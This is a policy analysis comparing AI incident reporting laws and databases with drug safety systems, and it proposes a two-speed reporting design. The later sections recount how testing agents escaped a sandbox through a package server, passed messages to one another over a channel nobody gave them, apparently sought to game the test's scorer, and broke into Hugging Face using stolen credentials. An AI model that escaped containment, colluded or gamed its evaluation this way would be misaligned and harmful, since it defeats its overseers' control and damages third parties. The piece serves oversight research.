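The reports can be very short. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law doesn't require a separate field for the model's version or for who was hurt. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas a drug company must send a follow-up.

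Members of the public can also report through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

The fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies they apply to. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both laws count a developer as "large" once its yearly revenue passes $500 million, and $1 million is 0.2% of that.

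### A break-in that California's law did not cover

California's law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone.
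- A model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

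A drug reaction counts as serious if it puts one patient in hospital overnight. Under California's AI law, an injury to one person makes an incident reportable only if the developer lost control of the model or somebody interfered with its weights.

The gap became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody was hurt, and the damage was presumably far below a billion dollars. Most people would want a regulator to hear about such an incident, but it became public because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

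In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation as well. Serious incidents would include behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the July break-in, but it is still narrow and wouldn't cover bad medical advice, for example.

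*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California, recommends broader incident reporting and giving the state power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. The legislature would have to pass these proposals. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, also concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

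### Where the reports can go next

National centres send their reports to Uppsala because WHO's programme asks them to, and EU law obliges EMA to send its reports there. No AI agency has an equivalent arrangement. California's office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and suitable state agencies, according to the copy of the law on the legal site Counsel Stack. The list includes no foreign or international body. Before passing anything on, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

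New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion, a phrase that might cover foreign governments without explicitly including them. In the EU, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports on the largest models go to the AI Office. Nobody is responsible for combining or publishing them.

The United States also has no national body that collects AI incident reports. A developer may eventually have to report the same incident to California, New York and Illinois, and an international body would have to deal with each state or wait for the federal government to set up a national system. California's law says the state may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require them to report to California. That would give the country a single collector, but California, which would have been receiving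 reports the longest, could stop getting them.

The first official figures are due from January 2027, when California's office must start producing a yearly report with anonymised totals. New York's office must do the same from January 2028. A low Californian total wouldn't necessarily mean that few incidents had occurred, because it would leave out events like the Hugging Face break-in.

### The OECD's monitor and shared format

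The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, is the nearest thing to an international collection. It gathers news stories about AI harms and about hazards that might lead to harm, and anyone can search them by country, type of system or type of harm. The OECD's separate common reporting framework lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws. Countries could use the framework to design compatible forms, but it doesn't require anyone to submit one.

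Reporting is uneven in both VigiBase and the monitor, and neither records how many people used a product safely. But a VigiBase report normally starts with a patient, a clinician or a company that knows about a particular case. If the report lacks a date, UMC can ask the national centre for it, whereas an analyst who finds a gap in the monitor can only look for another news story. The monitor also has no member agencies that must respond to a warning, and researchers can download only 100 results at a time.

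News coverage is biased towards sudden, dramatic events, especially those reported in English. Journalists may never cover an algorithm that slowly pushes thousands of people into debt. Drug reports are biased too, but an undramatic side effect can still reach VigiBase if a pharmacist fills in a form.

### Two databases with six fields in common

Two public collections of AI harms, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (a repository of incidents and controversies), accept reports from anyone and check them before publication. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, submitted an incident to each and then compared the published data. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and AIAAIC held 905.

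The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC had only six fields in common: an incident number, a title, a description, the date, the system's developer and the organisation that used it. AIAAIC also recorded the country and the industry, while the AI Incident Database recorded who was harmed. A researcher counting the patients harmed by AI in India would therefore need both databases. Neither had enough information to judge how severe an incident was.

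Adding the two totals would also count some events twice, because 25 of the AI Incident Database's entries came from AIAAIC. Definitions of an incident also differ. AIAAIC included a story about scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions, which is probably not an incident by the OECD's definition.

The AI Incident Database depended on very few people. One contributor had submitted 23% of its incidents, and seven sources (one of them "anonymous") accounted for about 70%. If a few volunteers lost interest, recorded incidents could fall sharply without AI becoming any safer. Most of the database's news stories came from American and European outlets. In AIAAIC, 47% of incidents were in the United States and 2% in India.

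These figures are more than two years old. The AI Incident Database had grown to 1,200 incidents by October 2025, but it was still collecting news reports.

### When more stories don't mean more danger

*A pragmatic classification framework* tries to separate the harm AI causes from how much people use it. Its test case is how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support.

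The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matches in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Of the 12, six described individuals, three were safety tests and three were general stories, including one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The researchers also used an AI tool to estimate the number of harms behind each entry. Its estimate for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025 in total, mainly because of two general stories.

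The researchers couldn't answer the question from news stories, so they made a rough estimate from other data. They multiplied the number of Americans who use chatbots each week by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of users who have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then multiplied the result by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's own tests.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
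|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the total number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, or 1.6 million. A regulator might miss this increase if it saw only the rate per conversation, or ban something that was improving if it saw only the total.

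These estimates rest on uncertain assumptions. The researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and OpenAI measured bad responses in "challenging" conversations, so the true shares may be lower. When the researchers allowed for errors in their inputs, they estimated only a 59% chance that the rate was falling while use grew. Their method gave no usable estimate for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because nobody knows how many attempts fail.

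Comparing the three individual cases with the 4 million bad responses shows how little can be learned from a news database about the size of such a problem. It doesn't show that almost every case goes unreported, since most bad responses presumably injure nobody. Most of the useful data came from one company, which chose to publish them.

Self-driving cars allow a better test, because California makes companies that test them report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the official records had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 0 means they were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together. Shifting one series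 by up to six months to allow for late news stories raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could be chance.

The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases adapted from epidemic monitoring. The phases run from no recorded cases, through rapid growth, to a harm that is rare and under control. A regulator might, for instance, require reporting during rapid growth and do routine checks once the harm is under control. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

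The comparison is a little unfair because the news database's 75 incidents appear to include Teslas under human supervision and crashes in other states, which the Californian records would leave out, and many of the official collisions were probably too minor for the news. Even so, a regulator who relied on news stories would have had almost no idea when crashes were rising. The stories were also late, by an average of 170 days for self-driving cars, which is within the range of delays that Hashiguchi and colleagues found for drugs.

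Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide which phase a harm is in, using the counts as one piece of evidence. They show that a reader of the incident reports can identify when the companies Waymo and Cruise entered or left California's roads. But the researchers already knew that history, so this is weak evidence that a panel of experts could do the same for an unfamiliar harm.

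The researchers also tried the method on 296 deepfake incidents and found that the risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. No official record exists to check this result against. To estimate how widely people used deepfake tools, they counted the "stars" that programmers had given to eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars are a poor measure of how many criminals use the tools.

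Journalists may report claims from AI incident databases without waiting for better data. The AI Incident Database published a blog post claiming that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported that a "study" had found fraud "on an industrial scale".

### A chatbot case in the drug format

An invented case shows how much of a drug safety report would work for an AI incident. On the evening of 2 May 2027, a 24-year-old student in Madrid tells a study app that he wants to hurt himself. The app, made by StudyCo, runs on a model from a larger firm, ModelCo. Over two hours, its replies encourage him instead of urging him to get help. He injures himself, spends two nights in hospital and recovers. On 4 May, his sister finds the conversation on his laptop and tells StudyCo.

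StudyCo could enter the case in E2B-style fields as follows.

| Field in a drug report | Entry for the chatbot case | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide case number | ES-STUDYCO-00093 | Transfers |
| Date first received | 20270504 | Transfers |
| Reporter | The user's sister, not a health professional | Transfers |
| Patient | Man, 24 | Transfers |
| Reaction as coded | The MedDRA code for intentional self-injury | Transfers |
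| Start, seriousness and outcome | 20270502; hospital stay: true; recovered | Transfers |
| Narrative | What happened, in order | Transfers |
| Suspect drug | The study app and ModelCo's model | Needs replacing |
| Batch number | The exact version of the model | Needs replacing |
| Dose | 140 messages in two hours, with the app's instructions and settings | Needs replacing |
| Other drugs | Connected tools, such as web search and a memory of earlier chats | Needs replacing |
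| Whether the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again | Engineers replayed the messages 200 times, and the model encouraged self-harm in 31 | Needs replacing |
| Route by which the drug entered the body | – | No counterpart in AI |
| – | Whether a safety filter detected the danger | No counterpart in E2B |
| – | How many people used the same version that day | No counterpart in E2B |

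The fields about people and time transfer almost unchanged. The product fields need new contents, but their structure is still useful. For example, StudyCo could list its own instructions, ModelCo's model and the search tool as separate suspected causes.

The replay field should give the number of failures and the number of attempts, not just a yes or no. If the model fails in 31 of 200 replays (15.5%), an engineer who tries only ten times has a 19% chance (0.845¹⁰) of seeing no failures.

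The full conversation is the best evidence, and the newer version of E2B would let StudyCo attach it. But the contents of an attachment are hard to count or search, and this one would include two hours of a young man's private thoughts. A national authority might keep the conversation and send only the coded fields abroad.

Existing systems would record much less. The six fields that the two public databases share would record the date, a description and the names of the two firms, but there is no separate field for the student's age, his recovery or the model's version. California's form would record even less.

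StudyCo might not have to report the case. In California, a chatbot that gives terrible advice probably doesn't count as a "loss of control", and one injury is far below the catastrophic threshold. In the EU, the case might qualify as a serious incident if ModelCo's model falls into the systemic-risk category. ModelCo would then have to report it, but may never hear of the student unless StudyCo passes on the complaint.

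### The dictionaries and numbers needed to count such cases

Suppose Spain, Brazil and Japan each receive ten reports like this one. To count them together, an international body would need standard terms for the harm, for what the AI did and for the product.

AI incident reports could use MedDRA's terms for physical and mental harm, but MedDRA has none for a wrongly refused loan. A dictionary of AI behaviour would have to distinguish a chatbot that encouraged self-harm from one that failed to discourage it. The self-harm study counted the two together, although they may need different fixes. Like MedDRA, the dictionary should have several levels, so that an analyst can count either behaviour alone or all dangerous replies about mental health. The dictionary could build on earlier work in which software sorted the AI Incident Database's entries by the causes and types of risk listed in a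 repository from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

The product dictionary would be the equivalent of WHODrug. It would record that the study app in Madrid and a companion app in Osaka both run on ModelCo's model, and which version each used on a given date. Without it, 30 reports about one faulty model could look like isolated complaints about 30 apps. It would be harder to maintain than WHODrug because ModelCo and its customers would have to supply the date of every model update or switch.

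AI case numbers could follow the pattern used in drug safety reports, and each number should stand for one harmed person. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, one number may cover a single suicide or a statement about a million users. A second number could identify the fault and link the cases of everyone harmed by the same version of a system, without merging them.

Duplicate AI incident reports might be easier to find than duplicate drug reports. If the student's sister also writes to the Spanish authority, her two reports will have different case numbers, just like the Portuguese pharmacist's. But both could include the code that StudyCo's system automatically creates for the conversation. A computer could then match the reports exactly, without comparing ages and dates. StudyCo would have to show users the code and scramble it so that outsiders couldn't use it to look up the conversation.

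To compare rates between Spain, Brazil and Japan, the international body would also need the firms' user numbers for each country and each version.

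## A fast AI emergency measured against the reporting deadlines

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is one of the best-documented AI emergencies so far. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, have published dated accounts of it. The dates show how well a reporting chain like the one for medicines would have worked.

### How the agents got in

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each copy of a model worked as an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. All the agents could reach one internal server, which supplied software packages. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

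Some of those tasks were probably impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found flaws in the package server and used it to leave one another messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with login credentials they had found exposed online. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack.

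The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, copied four private code repositories and collected keys to other internal systems. In its first public statement, OpenAI said the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but METR concluded they were mainly looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked.

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied what the agents did but not how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the dates for those steps come mainly from OpenAI's own report.

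### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server; around this time an OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that someone has taken over the package server, and start to rebuild it |
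| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing whose AI attacked it |
| 19 July | Another alert goes off at OpenAI, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

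It is unclear when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says it detected the attack "earlier this week". But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to Saturday 11 July. Software may have detected the first signs that weekend, before staff understood them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

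The two companies discovered by accident that they were investigating the same attack. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server.

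The US government first heard about the incident from the victim, Hugging Face, which contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July. It is unclear when OpenAI notified any government. On 31 July, the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity were still asking for a briefing, in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

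Some facts came out much later. On 25 September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that OpenAI's agents had also targeted US government sites.

### The attack on the drug timetable

Under the rules for medicines, day 0 would have been 20 July, when OpenAI first had the equivalent of the four elements of a valid report: a victim, a harm, a product and someone to report it. Suppose the company had taken all the time allowed, its national authority had sent reports abroad once a quarter, and an international body had screened them as EMA screens EudraVigilance.

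| Step | Latest date | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Company's report, 15 days after day 0 | 4 August | 22 |
| Quarterly transfer to the international body | 30 September | 79 |
| Next monthly statistical table | 31 October | 110 |
| Next quarterly statistical table | 31 December | 171 |

Every step comes too late to stop the attack, and a shorter deadline wouldn't have changed that. With 72 hours from 20 July, as New York's law will allow, OpenAI's report would have been due ten days after the attack ended. OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly within a day of finding it. As with drug reports, most of the delay came before the company knew what had happened, and a deadline that starts when the company finds out can't shorten that delay.

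A duty to report near misses would have started the reporting period earlier. If day 0 had been 27 June, when staff traced an alert to the hacking test, a 15-day report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. A 24-hour report on the takeover that staff found on 5 July would have been due on 6 July, the day before the tests resumed, and an official who read it might have asked OpenAI to delay them.

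But the official might also have seen no reason to object. OpenAI had closed the flaw it knew about, and the managers in charge of incident response hadn't realized that agents were sending one another messages, so the report might not have mentioned the messages. OpenAI now accepts that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

### What a later report could still have done

Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, three days before agents in another OpenAI test took over parts of OpenAI's own systems. If one office had held both OpenAI's record of the earlier takeover and Hugging Face's evidence, it could have matched the server name in the two without any statistics. OpenAI could then have stopped its tests before 19 July.

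Other victims also needed a warning. On 28 July, in an updated public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services during the attack. It was still notifying the owners of affected services. A written report on 4 August, with follow-ups as OpenAI found more accounts, could have shown an authority which owners OpenAI had not yet notified.

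Other AI developers could have used the information for months, since models at Anthropic and Meta had escaped too. A developer that learned how the agents got out could check its own package server and remove impossible tasks from its tests. Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

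Hugging Face also advised other companies to prepare an AI model that they can run on their own computers before an attack. When its staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so the staff had to use a model they could run themselves. This advice would still be just as useful if companies received it in October instead of July.

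### Why the drug timetable does not fit

The agents worked far faster than people can write and read reports. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to controlling several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of linked machines). The 15 days allowed for a drug report is more than 27 times that long. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* replays 17,613 logged actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of about 3,500 a day.

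Nobody had to collect many cases, or compare observed with expected reports, to know that an intruder with stolen keys was cause for alarm. The screening method would also have missed this attack, because a single report can't stand out clearly from chance by UMC's measure.

Only a few organisations could do anything useful. OpenAI could stop the tests, Hugging Face could cancel its keys, the maker of the package software could fix the flaw, and the owners of the other accounts could change their passwords. VigiBase gives its reports to almost every country, but most governments could have done nothing about this attack on 11 July.

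Some of the details were also dangerous. Until the software maker released a fix, a full description of the flaw would have shown criminals how to break into other companies that used the same product. Even Hugging Face's later replay leaves out live credentials and server names.

These four problems don't always occur together. If a faulty update to a hospital sorting tool reaches a thousand hospitals overnight, the harm spreads just as fast, but all of them need a warning, and it contains nothing secret. An emergency channel therefore can't have one fixed list of recipients.

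### Harms that only pooling would reveal

The drug system's timetable would be much less of a problem for a slow and scattered harm. Suppose companion chatbots sometimes persuade people with epilepsy to stop taking their tablets, leading to one hospital admission a year in each of 40 countries. Each national authority would have one isolated case a year, and if the apps run on models from several firms, no firm would see more than a few. An international database would receive 40 reports a year, or about one every nine days.

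If each report took three months to arrive, about ten more people would be harmed in the meantime. Without the database, though, people might never notice the pattern.

Analysts can also partly correct for late reports when a harm continues for years. Abraham and colleagues describe nowcasting, a method from epidemiology that uses past delays to estimate how many recent events are not yet in the records. If only half of all reports usually arrive within three months, an analyst who has ten reports from last quarter can expect about ten more. Nowcasting does not help with an attack that is over in three days.

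The Hugging Face attack followed smaller events that nobody had connected. Agents first left a file on the package server in April, and over the next two months different OpenAI staff saw different parts of the problem. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the company has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

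Comparable records of those events, and of similar ones at other companies, could help analysts explain why agents escape. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. That suggests impossible tasks make escapes more likely, but the evidence comes from one test at one company. If every developer reported whether the agent's task was solvable, analysts could check whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

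### How WHO's open-source system finds outbreaks

Public health has a faster system than VigiBase. WHO and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a web platform that gathers news stories, social media posts and other public information about possible health threats. Its users can act on one credible story without waiting for a clinician to file a form.

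In *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026) tested how Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, used EIOS in 2023. Every weekday morning, an officer read the new articles from 56 chosen sources and picked out events that met any of five criteria: a public health impact, something unusual or unexpected, a risk of spreading between countries, a risk of travel or trade restrictions, or strong media interest in Germany.

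The officer then checked the event against official sources and took it to a daily meeting, where the team decided whether to report it. Events the team chose to report went into a daily report to the health ministry and a weekly one on Fridays. A ministry could therefore learn of an event within a working day of the news story, although news that broke on a Saturday had to wait until Monday.

In two weeks of July 2023, the team reported 20 events, 16 of which it had found through EIOS. The researchers also tried a longer list of more than 1,000 sources. With it, they found events slightly sooner and missed slightly fewer, but the number of articles rose from 1,138 to 35,546. At 15 seconds an article, an officer would need just under half an hour a day for the short list and almost 15 hours for the long one.

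The evaluation covers one team for two weeks and can't count events that no source mentioned. Still, it is good evidence that a small team can screen public information every day if it chooses its sources carefully.

A similar desk for AI could have seen Hugging Face's notice by the morning of Friday 17 July and passed it on that day, 18 days before a 15-day company report would have been due. The desk could not have helped during the attack, because nothing was public until 16 July. The OECD's monitor already gathers news about AI harms, so the desk would still need only an officer who reads it every morning and a ministry that expects the officer's calls.

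### A two-speed arrangement

An AI reporting system could combine an emergency call with a slower written report. Nobody appears to have published a full design for this, but most of the parts exist.

| | Fast lane | Slow lane |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Any one of the four triggers below | Any AI incident or near miss that the law covers |
| When the clock starts | When an alert goes off or someone raises the alarm | When the company has the minimum facts |
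| Time limit | 24 hours at most | 15 days, then follow-ups |
| Who hears | The victim, anyone else who can stop the harm, and a national duty desk | The national authority, then the international database |
| What they receive | A few lines and a phone number | A coded case report |

The triggers for the fast lane could be as follows:

- An AI system gets past a limit that its operator set, such as a block on internet access.
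- It enters another organisation's systems, or tries to.
- Separate agents coordinate through a channel that nobody gave them.
- The harm could reach more people or systems before the next working day.

The first three triggers resemble the warning signs that OpenAI plans to use to raise the alarm internally. The fourth would cover the faulty hospital update. As in the German system, one trigger is enough. None of them depends on the amount of damage, which is often unknown on the first day. California's law does depend on deaths or very large losses, so it did not cover this attack. Pho reports that state senator Scott Wiener considers that a mistake.

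The 27 June alert would have met at least one trigger, because staff had traced it to agents that were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. OpenAI would have had to phone the duty desk by 28 June, 13 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The call would have helped only if someone at the desk had known enough to ask why the test was still running.

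A call to the authorities can't replace an automatic stop inside the company. On 19 July, OpenAI's alert went off at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents broke out of their container onto the machine running it and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find something worrying. In serious cases, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. Under that rule, they would have paused the tests at about 13:00. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is its own estimate, made with hindsight.

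The written case report would follow within 15 days of the call and keep the same case number. It would identify the exact model, the safeguards that were switched off, the task the agent was working on and any earlier alerts. Fifteen days is too short to establish the cause of an incident this complicated. The main reports on the Hugging Face attack came out on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's first statement (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The first version would therefore be provisional, and the company would add to it as the investigation went on.

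The final version should not come from the company alone. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Once the software maker had fixed the flaw, the national authority could send a version without the attack method to the international database.

### Cost, false alarms and the temptation of the slow lane

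Staffing a desk to answer calls at any hour is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes at least five full-time staff once holidays and illness are included, and they must understand AI well enough to ask useful questions. That is a lot for a small country that may get one call a year. Neighbouring countries could share a desk, or a cybersecurity agency that already takes urgent calls could add AI to its work.

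False alarms would be manageable if the triggers were narrow. Even if all of OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control had happened within one year, the desk would have received fewer than two calls a week from that company. A rule requiring a separate call about each agent would have produced 1,200 calls about one set of tests in July, so the law should require one call per event. The German test shows how quickly broader triggers add work, and staff who take too many calls about harmless events may stop listening closely.

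False alarms also force the company to halt a test and possibly lose days of work. But a confidential call does less damage than a public one. When European countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in 2021, the public heard at once and confidence fell. The duty desk could investigate first and warn the public only if people needed to protect themselves.

The hardest problem is that the company would usually decide which lane to use. Drug law's three-day limit for emerging safety issues has the same weakness. OpenAI's on-call staff did not think the test had to stop on 27 June. They may have been sincere, but a company that wanted to avoid an urgent call could say the same thing.

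A company that expects to be in court has more reason to describe an event as routine and report it under the slower deadline. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted letters. METR worried while writing its report that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

Lawmakers could extend the American rule that a drug company's report is not necessarily an admission to cover emergency calls. They could also fine companies for failing to call, and let inspectors compare the log of internal alerts with the calls the desk received. Starting the clock at the alert would make that comparison simple, because software records the time of each alert.

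Inspectors would still find nothing in the log if no alert had gone off. OpenAI apparently didn't realise anything was wrong between 8 July, when the agents got back online, and the alert of 19 July. Only Hugging Face could have called the desk during the attack, so the fast lane would also have to accept calls from victims who don't yet know whose AI is attacking them.
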